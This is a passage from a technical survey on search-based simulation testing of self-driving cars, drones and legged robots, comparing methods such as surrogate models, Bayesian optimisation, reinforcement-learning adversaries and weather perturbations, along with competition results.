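Ul Haq and colleagues tested their tool, SAMOTA, on Pylot, a driving system containing several neural networks, in the CARLA simulator, where one scenario took 5 to 10 minutes. SAMOTA simulates an initial set of scenarios and fits three kinds of model to the results: Kriging, polynomial regression and a radial basis function network. A genetic algorithm then searches using only the models' predictions. For each safety requirement that the car has not yet violated, SAMOTA simulates the candidate with the worst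 predicted score and the candidate on which the three models disagree most, because the true score of the second will improve the models most. With six requirements, each round needs at most 12 simulations.

SAMOTA next clusters the most dangerous scenarios found so far, fits a separate model to each cluster and searches again within each cluster. In more than 300 hours of experiments, it found more safety violations, and found them faster, than FITEST, FITEST's predecessor MOSA and random search.

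Surrogates can imitate the whole course of a run as well as its score. *DreamTest* (2026) looks for failures of learned control systems using a *world model*, a neural network that predicts how an environment will respond to each action. It then checks up to 50 of its best candidates in the real simulator. In DonkeyCar, a simulated small self-driving car, an accurate world model made the genetic algorithm's results worse. The algorithm found 36.8 failures per search on average, but 33.0 of them were exact replays of the same crashes, leaving 3.8 new failures. Ranking candidates by their predicted danger found 12.2 new failures. Less accurate models led the genetic algorithm to more kinds of failure, probably because their noisy scores pushed it away from crashes it had already found. The best search algorithm differed between the three environments tested.

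*SimFusion* (2026) uses a fast simulator and a detailed one, and trains a classifier to help decide which scenarios need the detailed one. It found failures up to three times faster than a search that used only the detailed simulator. On the driving system Autoware, it took 44 seconds per confirmed failure, compared with 99 seconds for a surrogate-assisted search. Collecting training data took another 7.4 hours, which raises *SimFusion*'s time to 62 seconds per failure when spread over six test campaigns. With only one campaign, it would take roughly 150 seconds per failure, longer than the surrogate-assisted search.

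### Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation uses a surrogate to choose every simulation. The surrogate is usually a Gaussian process (also called Kriging), which gives each candidate x a predicted score μ(x) and an uncertainty σ(x). One common rule, GP-UCB, picks the candidate with the largest μ(x) + κσ(x), where a larger κ favours more uncertain candidates. Suppose the model predicts 0.8 for one scenario, with an uncertainty of 0.1, and 0.6 for another, with an uncertainty of 0.3. With κ = 2 the totals are 1.0 and 1.2, so the algorithm simulates the second scenario despite its lower prediction.

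Choosing each run with a Gaussian process suits searches limited to tens or hundreds of runs. The time to fit an exact Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of runs, and its predictions are poor when there are many parameters and few data.

*Where World Models Break* (2026) tested Bayesian optimisation on a search for inputs that make world models fail, choosing 64 inputs from a library of 12,016. GP-UCB reached a threshold failure score of 1.60 in 40.6% of its runs, against 10.9% for random search. A new method called BasinLens reached it in 54.7%, though its lead over GP-UCB was not statistically significant. Random search's rate is about what one would expect if one input in 550 reached the threshold. The best score in each run differed much less, averaging 1.547 for GP-UCB and 1.512 for random search, so Bayesian optimisation helped mainly in finding the few worst inputs.

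### Adversaries that react

A genetic algorithm usually fixes the whole scenario before the run starts. *MARL-OT* (2025) criticises this for limiting how other road users can interact with the ego vehicle. A reinforcement learning agent instead acts during the run. At each step it observes the state s, such as the positions and speeds of the vehicles, and takes an action a, such as making the car in front brake. It then receives a reward r, which is higher when a crash is closer.

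Q-learning, an early method of this kind, keeps a table of values Q(s, a), each estimating the total future reward from taking action a in state s. After every step it makes the update

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)],

where s′ is the next state and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. The learning rate α sets how far each new result moves the estimate, and γ sets how much future rewards count. Because credit passes back from later states to earlier ones, the agent can learn that a harmless-looking lane change sets up a collision several seconds later.

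DeepCollision was an early tool that used reinforcement learning to set up environments meant to cause crashes. Nguyen and colleagues gave their agent, AVASTRA, more information about the driving system's internal state, such as the error in its estimate of its own position. On four roads, AVASTRA caused 30% to 115% more collisions than DeepCollision and did up to 275% better than random search.

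MORLOT, a 2023 tool from the group behind SAMOTA, keeps a separate Q-table for each of its six requirements. At each step, it uses the table for the unviolated requirement that appears closest to being violated. Its developers reported that it clearly outperformed random testing, but Giamattei and colleagues could not confirm this. They reran the experiment on TransFuser, a neural driving system, in CARLA, with 4 hours per run and 20 runs on each of three routes. They found an option in the code that changed how the tool detected violations. By default, random testing registered a collision only if the calculated distance reached zero. The simulator's collision sensors often fired when this distance was still slightly above zero, and only MORLOT counted those collisions.

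When random testing could use the sensors too, its average on the straight road rose from 1.70 violations per run to 6.20, against 6.15 for MORLOT. Random testing averaged 15.35 on the left turn and MORLOT 16.35, and on the right turn they averaged 5.30 and 5.45. None of the differences in requirements coverage was statistically significant.

MORLOT learned very little because it described each state with 19 mostly continuous variables and treated every new combination of values as a new state. The agent rarely saw the same state twice, and its table of learned values grew almost in proportion to the number of steps. MORLOT also spent much of its budget trying to make the car hit fixed objects. These attempts never succeeded but kept earning high rewards.

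Giamattei and colleagues then replaced the table with a neural network (a method called DQN), which can apply what it learns in one state to similar ones. The agent controlled the car in front, and its only goal was to make the ego vehicle hit that car. It caused about twice as many collisions as random testing on the straight road and the right turn, but fewer on the left turn. The agent received a small reward at every step for being close to the ego vehicle and a very large one for a collision. On the left turn, it learned to steer back towards the ego vehicle and collect the small rewards without causing many crashes. Under random testing, the actions mostly cancelled out, so the car in front drove straight into an obstacle at the bend and stopped partly in the lane, where the ego vehicle hit it.

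### What tools use in 2025 and 2026

Evolutionary search is still usually the core method. Drivora's testing engine uses it, and Cheng and colleagues plan to add changes chosen by reinforcement learning. *SafePlanner* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2026) analyses the code of Apollo's planner to find how it can switch between situations, such as from following a lane to turning at a traffic light. It builds a starting scenario around each switch that can be simulated, then evolves the behaviour of the surrounding vehicles. Its oracles check for collisions, cars that stop moving and cars that fail to reach their destination. Of 20,635 tests, 520 showed hazardous behaviour, which Kim, Han and colleagues traced to 15 root causes.

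Other tools combine evolutionary search with a learned agent. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) describes RIGAA, which puts a pre-trained reinforcement-learning agent inside a genetic algorithm. *Dynasto* (Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues, 2026) uses the two in sequence. First, an adversary is trained by reinforcement learning to make the ego vehicle crash, with a bonus for crashes that leave the ego vehicle enough room to react. A genetic algorithm then replays the adversary's recorded actions from different starting positions, lanes and speeds, while the ego vehicle responds anew each time.

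### When search beats random testing

Random search chooses scenarios without using any score. *Using Cooperative Co-evolutionary Search to Generate Metamorphic Test Cases* (2024) calls it a "sanity check", because an algorithm gains nothing from its extra complexity if it cannot beat random search. If a fraction p of the search space fails, random search finds at least one failure in n runs with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When 5% of scenarios fail, 60 runs find a failure 95% of the time. When 0.1% fail, the same 60 runs find one 6% of the time. Guided search is therefore most useful when failures are rare, provided its score leads towards them.

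Humeniuk and colleagues compared several methods on two driving controllers in HighwayEnv, a simple two-dimensional motorway simulator. Each method had a budget of 4,000 evaluations and at least ten repetitions. They measured effect size with Cliff's delta, which compares every run of one method with every run of the other and takes the share of pairs the first method wins minus the share it loses. An effect is conventionally considered large from 0.474, meaning the first method wins at least 74% of pairs if there are no ties.

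A genetic algorithm that evolved fixed sequences of manoeuvres beat random manoeuvres on both controllers, with a large effect. The reinforcement-learning adversary beat that genetic algorithm, with medium to large effects. Dynasto's combination did best, finding up to 70% more valid failures than the adversary alone. On the second controller, Dynasto's own genetic algorithm found 31% more failures than random sampling of the starting conditions, a medium effect.

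The advantage was much smaller for the variety of failures. Humeniuk and colleagues grouped crashes by the sequence of events leading up to them, such as a cut-in followed by braking. The genetic algorithm found slightly more groups than random sampling, but the difference was not statistically significant. Failure counts can also mislead because many failures may share a cause. SafePlanner's 520 hazardous runs average about 35 per root cause.

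Chance affects all these comparisons, because two runs of the same algorithm usually give different results. *Data-Driven Search-based Software Engineering* (2018) passes on the advice to repeat each experiment at least 30 times with different random seeds, the numbers that start a computer's random sequence. Giamattei and colleagues used 20 repetitions, and Nejati and colleagues ten. The team behind the 2018 paper once accidentally reset the seed to 1 inside an experiment's inner loop, and lost two years of research to an effect that turned out to be a statistical fluke.

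## Searching over lighting and weather

In the running example, the dusk collision depends on the assumption that low light adds half a second to the time the car needs to notice a pedestrian. To check this for a particular car, a tester has to run its software on the same crossing in low light, and then search for the combinations of darkness, rain, fog and glare that it handles worst.

### What bad conditions do to cameras and lidar

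In the dark, a camera must either collect light for longer, which blurs moving objects, or amplify a weak signal, which adds noise. A low sun ahead of the car whites out part of the image, and light scattering inside the lens spreads a pale haze over the rest. Rain leaves drops on the lens, and the glare from the wet road hides lane markings.

Fog scatters light on its way to the camera, which multiplies an object's contrast with its background by e^(−βd), where d is the object's distance from the camera and β is larger in thicker fog. Visibility is usually defined as the distance at which contrast falls to 5% of its fog-free value, which is about 3/β. In fog with a visibility of 50 m, β is about 0.06 per metre, so a pedestrian 25 m away keeps about 22% of their contrast.

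Lidar measures distance by timing laser pulses that bounce off objects. It supplies its own light, so it works in the dark, but its pulses cross the fog twice, and the same pedestrian returns only about 5% of the light they would return in clear air. Raindrops and snowflakes also reflect some pulses, which adds points to the data where there is no obstacle. In *How Do We Fail?*, Delecki, Itkina and colleagues (2022) used reinforcement learning to find likely failures of lidar perception in rain, fog and snow.

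Lighting and weather have contributed to real crashes. The examples in *DeepTest* (Tian, Jana and colleagues, 2017) include a crash in rain during a Hyundai competition in 2014 and the fatal Tesla crash of 2016, in which the camera missed a white truck against a bright sky.

### Three ways to change the weather

A tester can change the simulator's own weather settings. The new conditions then apply to the whole scene, and also to tyre grip and lidar if the simulator models those effects. But the search is limited to the kinds of weather that the developers built into the simulator.

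Image transformation alters each camera picture before the software receives it, for example by dimming it or adding rain streaks. This works on recordings and in any simulator, and usually takes a few milliseconds per picture. But it leaves the lidar data and the road surface as they were on a dry day, and a simple fog filter dulls near and distant objects equally.

A generative model can also redraw the scene at night or in a dust storm. Its images can look much more natural, but the model may change the road's position in the image.

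### From altered photographs to search

The first approach was to transform existing images. DeepTest, by Tian and colleagues, applied nine changes to photographs from a public driving dataset: brightness, contrast, shifting, scaling, shearing, rotation, blur, fog and rain. The new images had no known correct steering angles, so DeepTest checked the outputs against a *metamorphic relation*, a rule about how two outputs should relate, in this case that the car should steer much the same way when only the conditions change. DeepTest combined changes to raise *neuron coverage*, the share of a network's units that at least one test input activates. It found thousands of errors in three steering networks.

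*DeepRoad* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) replaced the filters with a generative adversarial network, in which one network makes images and another is trained to tell them from real ones. DeepRoad was trained on photographs of real weather and also exposed thousands of inconsistencies in three driving networks. But it produces only one rainy version of each photograph, so there is nothing to search. Heavier rain, or rain at dusk, would require training another model.

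*Testing DNN-based Autonomous Driving Systems under Critical Environmental Conditions* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2021) presents TACTIC, a tool for searching over weather conditions. TACTIC uses MUNIT, an image-translation network that separates a picture's content (the road and trees) from its style (the light, clouds and amount of rain) and represents the style as a list of numbers, the style vector. Combining one style vector with every photograph in a dataset gives the whole drive the same weather, and changing the vector changes the weather.

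TACTIC's fitness function adds the average change in steering angle that a style causes to the share of not-yet-reached neuron behaviour that it reaches. The second part is meant to stop the search from finding the same kind of error repeatedly. At each step, the search makes a slightly changed copy of its current style and keeps the better of the two. It stops after 100 attempts without improvement, and TACTIC repeats the process until it has four styles.

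The table gives the number of pictures, out of 22,456, on which a steering network called Dave-orig changed its angle by more than 20°, averaged over ten repetitions.

| Condition | TACTIC | Random search with the same score | Four styles picked at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night | 13,790 | 4,783 | 270 |
| Sunshine | 197 | 81 | 104 |
| Rain | 3,480 | 188 | 45 |
| Snow by day | 3,397 | 749 | 198 |
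| Snow at night | 17,978 | 14,917 | 2,583 |

The random search in the middle column is the fairer comparison, because it also tries many styles and keeps the best. Compared with it, evolving the style helped a lot in rain but only modestly in snow at night, where bad styles are common. Finding one style took about 15 hours.

The numbers in a style vector have no labels, so when one causes steering errors, an engineer has to look at the generated images to work out which weather conditions are responsible. The oracle also assumes that the network steered correctly in the original photograph and that a good driver would steer the same way in snow. TACTIC's tests are all offline, so the steering errors never affected a car's motion.

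### Disturbing the camera while the car drives

PerturbationDrive applies image disturbances during a closed-loop test by intercepting each camera frame on its way to the driving software. To keep up with a simulator running at 30 frames per second, it must alter each frame within 33 ms. Each disturbance has five strength levels. The highest was set by eye, just below the point where people could no longer tell from the image how to drive.

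Leonhard and colleagues added moving effects, such as drops that slide down the lens, and disturbances that cover only the parts of the picture the network relies on most. They also added a search over tests that each combine a road, a type of disturbance and an intensity. The search represents each test as four numbers: the road's count of turns, its average curvature, the intensity level and the disturbance's rank by harm.

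The search uses NSGAII-DT, the tree-guided algorithm, with four objectives. It maximises the car's average and largest distances from the lane centre and the time until the car fails, and it minimises an indicator based on timeouts and unfinished runs. Maximising the time to failure is an odd choice because a car that drives perfectly lasts longest, so an algorithm that keeps every good trade-off will keep that harmless run alongside the dangerous ones.

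Leonhard and colleagues say that the default budget of 75 candidates over 50 generations gives up to 7,500 evaluations, but 75 × 50 is 3,750. They do not explain the doubling. Counting both parents and children in every generation would produce it, but the parents' scores are already known and need no new simulation. With 3,750 runs, the search takes about 31 hours instead of 62.5.

Leonhard and colleagues describe the search but report no results from it, so its advantage over simpler methods is unknown. Testing every combination is a strong alternative, since 49 disturbances at five levels give only 245 combinations, and 3,750 runs would be enough to try each one on 15 roads. The tool's greedy mode, which raises the intensity until the car fails, may be more useful to an engineer because it finds the mildest disturbance that the system cannot handle.

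The evidence about what these disturbances do comes from an earlier benchmark. Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025), in *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, tested the DAVE-2 lane keeper in two simulators, Udacity and Donkey Car. In each, they ran every disturbance at five intensities on ten roads, or 50 runs. This is the share of runs in which the car reached the end of the road:

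| Disturbance | Udacity | Donkey Car |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Snow | 30% | 96% |
| Fog | 54% | 90% |
| Frosted lens | 70% | 94% |
| Changed brightness | 92% | 96% |
| Changed contrast | 90% | 52% |
| False colours | 24% | 82% |

The same snow filter was nearly harmless in one simulator and very harmful in the other. Lambertenghi and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to how the simulators move the car, but they also trained a separate copy of DAVE-2 for each simulator, so the two causes cannot be separated. A ranking of disturbances from one set-up does not reliably predict the ranking in another.

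They then tried Udacity's built-in weather on roads that differed from the training roads. The lane keeper completed 64% of the roads in clear weather, 42% in rain, 35% in snow and 14% in fog. They report a 5% success rate for the darkest setting, but this conflicts with the seven failures they list for it, which on 15 roads would mean a success rate of about 50%. If the 50% figure is right, the car did better in the darkest setting than in two brighter night settings, where it completed 21% each, and a search that assumed less light always meant more danger would have focused on the wrong setting.

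Training the network further on disturbed images, with steering supplied by a conventional controller, raised success to 78% in rain and snow and 57% in fog. Success in clear weather also rose to 78%, so some of the gain came from training on new roads.

### Recorded weather and repainted scenes

In *DeepQTest*, a learning agent tries to cause collisions while the weather changes as it did in real data from San Francisco. The team trained 12 versions of the agent, one for each combination of four recorded weather conditions and three rewards. On four roads, with 20 repetitions, the tool took 10.57 seconds on average to cause a collision that met its realism constraints. The version that rewarded short times to collision also produced more realistic collisions than DeepCollision, and in less time. Using recorded data rules out impossible weather, such as thick fog that vanishes in a second,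 but the search can't include weather worse than what was recorded, and San Francisco has almost no snow.

Diffusion models can also widen the range of conditions tested. They learn to turn random noise into a picture step by step, and a written instruction such as "change season to autumn" can steer the result. In *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models*, Baresi, Hu and colleagues (2024) used three methods to repaint what a simulated car sees. *Instruction editing* alters the whole picture according to the text. *Inpainting* keeps the road's pixels and repaints everything else. *Inpainting with refinement* adds a light edit of the full picture, guided by the original edges, so that the road matches its new surroundings.

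Before a picture reaches the driving software, an automatic check compares the road's outline in the original and repainted versions, and rejects the picture if their similarity is below 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. The check rejected about 48% of the pictures from instruction editing, 12% from inpainting with refinement and under 1% from inpainting. Baresi and colleagues report that it wrongly accepted 3% of pairs when measured against human judgement, or 3 of the 87 pairs on which people agreed. Those 3 were about 6% of the 51 pairs the check accepted, which is a better guide to how many flawed pictures get through. Because the check compares only the road, it would accept a night scene that no real camera could produce.

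Diffusion models take one to two seconds per image and can render consecutive frames differently, so a tree might change shape as the car approaches. Baresi and colleagues therefore trained a small, fast network for each method and condition to imitate the diffusion model's output. The network took 12 ms per frame and lengthened a test of about 16 minutes by 2%.

They ran four lane keepers under nine conditions and three methods, 108 simulations in all, and counted 600 failures, meaning collisions or departures from the road. The simulator's built-in conditions had produced 31. Adding up their results by method shows where the failures came from:

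| Method | Failures in 36 simulations |
|---|---|
| Instruction editing | 411 |
| Inpainting | 97 |
| Inpainting with refinement | 92 |

More than two thirds of the 600 failures, 411 in all, came from the method whose pictures people rated least realistic. Baresi and colleagues suggest that odd-looking pictures may have misled the cars, so many of these failures may reflect flaws in the images rather than an inability to drive in a forest or at night. The failures were also concentrated in conditions far from the training data, with dust storm, forest and night scenes accounting for 363 of the 600 and sunny, summer and afternoon scenes for 69. Failures in repainted sunny afternoon scenes deserve an engineer's attention, because the lane keepers had trained on very similar scenes.

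In a smaller trial in CARLA, the same method tested InterFuser, which drives with three cameras and a lidar. InterFuser committed no infractions in the original scenes, but with repainted camera views it ran 25 red lights and hit three vehicles. The lidar data was unchanged, so these tests cannot show how a dust storm would affect the cameras and lidar together. Baresi and colleagues left out snow and rain because a slippery road requires different steering, and their method changes only how the road looks.

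Their study samples fixed conditions and does not search. Searching with their method would take a lot of computing, because every new condition needs its own fast network, which takes roughly four hours on a graphics processor. TACTIC avoids this by holding a continuous range of styles in one network, but it was never run in a closed loop. Song, Ye and colleagues (2025) reviewed 91 studies in *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*. The common limitations they list include heavy computing demands and weak performance on situations that are rare in the training data. The second is a particular problem when searching for unusual weather.

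### When a perception error makes the car unsafe

TACTIC's thousands of errors are differences between two steering angles, which don't show whether a car would have crashed. The best evidence on that question comes from steering networks. *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2021) tested three of them, Autumn, Chauffeur and Komanda, both offline and online. It extended *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (2019), which covered Autumn and Chauffeur.

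One study used 90 scenarios generated in the PreScan simulator, chosen so that every pair of values from any two of 32 attributes, including weather, appeared at least once. A network passed offline if its average steering error over the scenario stayed below 2.5°, and in closed loop if the car stayed within about a metre of the lane centre. The two limits match because a steering error of 2.5° would carry a car about a metre off course in 2.7 seconds at 30 km/h.

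The offline and closed-loop verdicts disagreed in 45.5% of scenarios for Autumn, 63.3% for Chauffeur and 60.0% for Komanda. In 150 of the 152 disagreements, the network passed offline and failed in closed loop. The two exceptions were borderline cases on short roads, where the road ended before the car had drifted far enough to fail.

Small errors explain most of this. In one scenario no single prediction was off by as much as 1°, yet the car ended up more than 1.5 m from the lane centre. If a steady error keeps a car pointed 1° away from the lane's direction at 30 km/h, the car drifts sideways by about 15 cm every second, or a metre in seven seconds. In an offline test the next recorded picture shows the car back in position, so the drift never builds up. *Mind the Gap!* (2021) calls average prediction error in general a poor estimate of how a network performs in the field.

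These networks drove badly in the simulator, failing 83% of all closed-loop scenarios, and a better system might show less disagreement. Still, the offline result added little, since networks that passed offline failed in closed loop 77% of the time, compared with 97% for those that failed offline. Ul Haq and colleagues also looked for conditions under which an engineer could trust the offline result and skip the simulation, but no rule they found predicted agreement between offline and closed-loop results with more than 71% accuracy.

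Newer results suggest that offline and closed-loop tests may also rank disturbances differently. Lambertenghi and colleagues tested SegFormer, a network that labels every pixel as road, car and so on, offline and scored it by the overlap between its labels and the true ones. The score was 0.66 on clean images, 0.41 with random bright and dark pixels, and 0.64 with a snow filter. The order reversed for the lane keeper in Udacity, which completed 96% of runs with the random pixels and 30% with snow. Part of the reversal may be due to the two networks doing different jobs rather than to the closed loop.

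An offline test of object detection can err in the opposite direction and report a failure that makes no difference, as with the one-frame glare that an object tracker compensates for. In the daylight crossing, the car at 50 km/h stops 4.3 m short of the pedestrian. Suppose its camera takes 20 pictures a second and the detector loses the pedestrian for one frame after braking has begun. With a tracker, the braking doesn't change. Without one, the software would release the brakes for a twentieth of a second and the car would stop about 0.7 m farther on, still more than 3.5 m short of the pedestrian.

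The same miss can matter if it comes earlier. Before the first detection the tracker has nothing to follow, so each further missed frame delays the braking and adds 0.7 m to the stopping distance. After six missed frames in a row, the car stops just short of the pedestrian, and after seven it hits them. Seven misses scattered through the braking would probably have no effect, but both drives get the same score in an offline test that reports the share of frames with a correct detection.

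This affects how to read TACTIC's counts, since it scores single pictures, while Ul Haq and colleagues averaged over whole drives. In snow at night, 80% of the pictures under its chosen styles produced steering changes above 20°, so the errors must have come in long runs, and a real car would very probably have left the road. The 45 errors under randomly chosen rain are 0.2% of the pictures and could all be isolated frames that wouldn't take a car off the road.

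## Searching over obstacles and terrain for robots

Searches for drones, legged robots and warehouse robots mostly change the physical surroundings rather than the light or weather, which affect what a system perceives. They move boxes and walls, reshape the ground or send people across the robot's path.

### How robot testing differs from road testing

Traffic law gives road tests many ready-made oracles, such as lane markings, speed limits and red lights. A robot crossing a factory floor has few such rules, so testers usually check only whether it reached its goal in time without hitting anything. The safe distance also varies between robots. The drone tests described below count a flight as unsafe if the drone comes within 1.5 m of an obstacle, while a four-legged robot can pass a corner with 10 cm to spare and still succeed. Chur and colleagues note that the variety of places where robots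 work makes it hard both to find extreme cases and to specify the right behaviour.

Road builders follow published standards that keep lane widths, slopes and bends within known ranges. But warehouses, farms and chemical plants have no common standard for the gap between obstacles, so the tester has to measure a site or guess which gaps are realistic.

The ground matters especially for a robot with legs. A foot on a slope slides when the tangent of the slope's angle exceeds the coefficient of friction. On a 15° ramp the tangent is 0.27, so the foot holds on dry metal with a coefficient of 0.4 but slips if oil lowers the coefficient to 0.2. A search that varies the slope but keeps the coefficient at 0.4 would record this ramp as safe.

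### Surrealist: starting from a real flight

*Simulation-based Test Case Generation for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (Khatiri, Panichella and Tonella, 2023) introduced Surrealist, a search tool for testing drones. It starts from the log of a real flight, because simulated tests may not resemble what drones meet in the field. Surrealist first adjusts box-shaped obstacles in the simulator until the simulated drone reproduces the recorded flight. It then moves, resizes and rotates the boxes to make the drone fly closer to them. The fitness function is the drone's minimum distance to any obstacle, and the search is greedy, building on whichever change brings the drone closer.

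Suppose a drone flies between two parallel walls, each 10 m long and 2.5 m from its path. Rotating one wall by 10° about its centre moves one end about 0.9 m closer to the path, which leaves 1.6 m. At 12° the clearance falls just below the 1.5 m limit. These figures assume the drone flies straight, but a real drone detects the wall and swerves, perhaps towards the other one. The search therefore has to simulate each layout to find out what happens.

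The same layout can also produce a different flight each time, because small differences in timing change what the drone sees and when it turns. *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety* (2025), a later experiment with Surrealist, started from six obstacle positions and flew every generated layout nine times, producing about 5,000 flight logs from roughly 550 layouts. It also added a term to the fitness function for how much the path varied between repeats. In one example, slightly shifting a single box was enough to send the drone onto an unsafe path.

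### A four-legged robot in industrial use

ANYmal is a four-legged robot that inspects industrial sites for problems such as gas leaks and faulty equipment. In *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems*, Khatiri, Viña Barrientos and colleagues (2025) adapted Surrealist to ANYmal, working with ANYbotics, the Swiss company that makes the robot. ANYmal's software has a locomotion part, which moves the legs and keeps the robot upright, and a navigation part, which plans its path. The team tested the local planner, the part of navigation that steers around nearby obstacles.

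They kept minimum distance as the fitness function but made three changes. The distance calculation treated the robot as a box, because the robot was too large to treat as a point, as one can with a drone. The search could move the robot's starting position, so that it approached the same doorway from different angles. The oracle classified each run as a success, a safety stop (a separate protective function halted the robot because it was about to hit something) or a timeout (the robot did not reach its goal in the time allowed).

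This time the search started from five layouts, called seeds, that the first author designed by hand rather than from real logs. In each, the robot had to walk 10 m in a straight line past two boxes side by side, two offset boxes, two cylinders, a narrow corridor or an L-shaped corridor. From these seeds, Surrealist generated 429 tests against an experimental planner, Exp-Nav-A. The team ran the same tests on a newer planner, Exp-Nav-B, then generated another 422 tests against it. The paper reports the first two columns of results, and the timeouts are the remaining tests.

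| Planner | Tests generated against | Success | Safety stop | Timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exp-Nav-A | Exp-Nav-A | 40.3% | 42.2% | 17.5% |
| Exp-Nav-B | Exp-Nav-A | 71.2% | 7.7% | 21.1% |
| Exp-Nav-B | Exp-Nav-B | 68.3% | 11.1% | 20.6% |

Exp-Nav-A had trouble with gaps narrower than 1.5 m. It either entered too aggressively and triggered a safety stop, or did not enter and ran out of time looking for another route. In the L-shaped corridor, it succeeded in only 23.1% of tests.

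Comparing the first two rows is slightly unfair to Exp-Nav-A, because the search chose those layouts to be hard for that planner. Comparing the first and third rows is fairer, since each planner is tested on layouts chosen to be hard for it, and the gap is still 28 points. Exp-Nav-B is clearly the better planner on layouts of this kind.

The evidence that the search adapts to each planner is weaker. Exp-Nav-B's success rate fell by only 2.9 points on the tests generated against it, which could easily be chance with about 400 tests in each suite. On the offset boxes it did better on its own tests, with 89.8% success against 69.2%. The pilot also did not compare the search with random obstacle placement, so it does not show how many of these failures an unguided generator would have found.

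Exp-Nav-B's remaining failures were mostly timeouts. In the L-shaped corridor, about 60% of the tests generated against it timed out. Minimum distance is a poor guide to such failures, because a robot that stalls in front of a gap may be well clear of both walls. A search for timeouts would need a second objective, such as the time taken or the distance left to the goal.

After the three-month pilot, ANYbotics used the tool for six months. A senior engineer who had not taken part in the pilot led the work. The team used three of the five seeds to generate tests against the current release, then ran those tests on four candidates for the next release. When field trials revealed two new kinds of failure, the first author generated tests to reproduce them in simulation.

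The results of those six months, including the tests, the failures and the planners' success rates, are confidential. The public evidence is a survey of eight ANYbotics engineers. All eight rated the tool effective or very effective at finding unknown failures, and half found its tests harder than the ones they usually wrote by hand. They valued it most for regression testing, or rerunning old tests on new software. Only three had used the tool themselves, and the other five knew it from presentations and discussions. Two of the paper's five authors work at ANYbotics.

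The hand-made seeds limit what the search can find. Every test is a variation on one of five simple layouts with regular shapes, flat ground and no moving obstacles. Engineers asked for stairs, ramps, irregular objects, moving obstacles and more realistic sensor noise. Starting from recorded failures, as the drone version does, would make the seeds less dependent on one person's judgement, but the team left that for future work.

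### The drone-testing competitions

A yearly competition gives the most direct comparison of search methods for robots, because every tool tests the same drone software with the same number of simulations. The software, PX4-Avoidance, is an open-source module that uses cameras to steer a drone around obstacles. The tools run their flights through Aerialist, a test bench that Khatiri, Panichella and Tonella (2024) describe in *Simulation-based Testing of Unmanned Aerial Vehicles with Aerialist*.

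A tool receives a mission, which is a list of points to fly through, and may only add box-shaped obstacles. The boxes must stand on the ground inside a marked area, rise above the drone's flight height, not overlap, and leave the drone a way through. The first edition allowed four boxes.

Khatiri, Saurabh and colleagues (2024) give the scoring rules in *SBFT Tool Competition 2024*, named after the workshop on search-based and fuzz testing that hosted it. A flight earns 5 points if the drone comes within 0.25 m of a box, 2 points within 1 m and 1 point within 1.5 m. A test's score is then

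10 × average points / (number of boxes² × average flight time in minutes).

A three-minute flight that comes within 0.25 m of one of two boxes scores 50 / (4 × 3), or about 4.2. With four boxes, the same flight scores about 1.0. The formula therefore gives higher scores to layouts with fewer boxes, which are also easier to rebuild outdoors.

Seven tools entered in 2024 and one withdrew. Each of the other six could run up to 200 simulations on each of six missions. The organisers randomly chose up to 20 tests from each tool's output, flew each test five times and compared the results with those of Surrealist, the baseline. Surrealist found failures on three missions, and each of the six tools found them on at least five.

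WOGAN-UAV came first with 53.69 points. It uses the method that Peltomäki and colleagues developed for roads, in which a network learns to generate inputs like the ones that have caused failures. TUMB came second with 52.00 points. It builds a tree of possible layouts, adding a box at each level and running more simulations on the promising branches. Surrealist scored 9.67 and came sixth of seven, ahead of TAIiST, which used a language model to generate obstacle layouts.

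In 2025, entrants could choose between two competitions. Khatiri, Zohdinasab and colleagues (2025) report two entrants in *SBFT Tool Competition 2025*, and the *UAV Testing Competition* at ICST, a software testing conference, had three. The budget fell to 100 simulations for each of three missions, and each tool now chose which 20 tests to submit for scoring.

| Year | First | Second | Surrealist (baseline) |
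|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | WOGAN-UAV | TUMB | 6th of 7 |
| 2025 | PRGenUAV-LFS | Evolv-1 | joint 4th of 6 |
| 2026 | Intelligent-UAV-Gen | TLQD | 3rd of 3 |

The 2025 ranking combines the two venues and comes from the winners' own talk, *Model-Based UAV Test Case Generation* (Shrinah and Bennett, 2025). The 2026 ranking is based on scores that Shrinah, Bennett and Eder (2026) calculated in *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs*, and it leaves out their own new tool.

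Instead of evolutionary search, the 2025 winner relies on a study of how the drone's planner chooses its path. *Pseudo-Random UAV Test Generation Using Low-Fidelity Path Simulator* (Shrinah and Eder, 2025) describes two walls placed to exploit that behavior. The first wall crosses the drone's route, with a third of its length on one side and two thirds on the other. The planner prefers headings close to the goal, so the drone goes around the short end. A second, longer wall stands close by at a right angle to the first, which forces the drone into a tight S-shaped path between them.

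Their tool draws the walls' positions and angles at random within ranges that preserve this arrangement. It then flies the drone through each layout in a simplified simulator, which runs the real planner but replaces the drone's flight dynamics with a few rules about speed and turning. Only layouts that bring the simplified drone within 1.5 m of a wall go on to the full simulator. *Evolv-1 at the ICST 2025 Tool Competition* (Lechthaler, Prandi and colleagues, 2025) describes an evolutionary tool that had a failure score of 13.04, against the winner's 17.26. With only 100 simulations, knowing how the planner works helped more than a general-purpose search. But the trap depends on how one planner behaves, and a team testing a different drone would have to design a new trap.

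These rankings are uncertain because the 2024 scores come from only one test suite per tool and mission, and only 1.69 points separated the top two tools. Surrealist's failure score on one mission was 4.16 in 2025 and 18.25 in 2026, with the same budget and formula. Either the tool changed or chance has a large effect on the scores.

#### How the competitions scored diversity

The organisers changed the measure of diversity every year. In 2024 they compared flight paths using *dynamic time warping*, which matches points on two paths, even if one flight was slower, and adds up the distances between the matched points. Tests with nearly identical paths reduced the tool's score.

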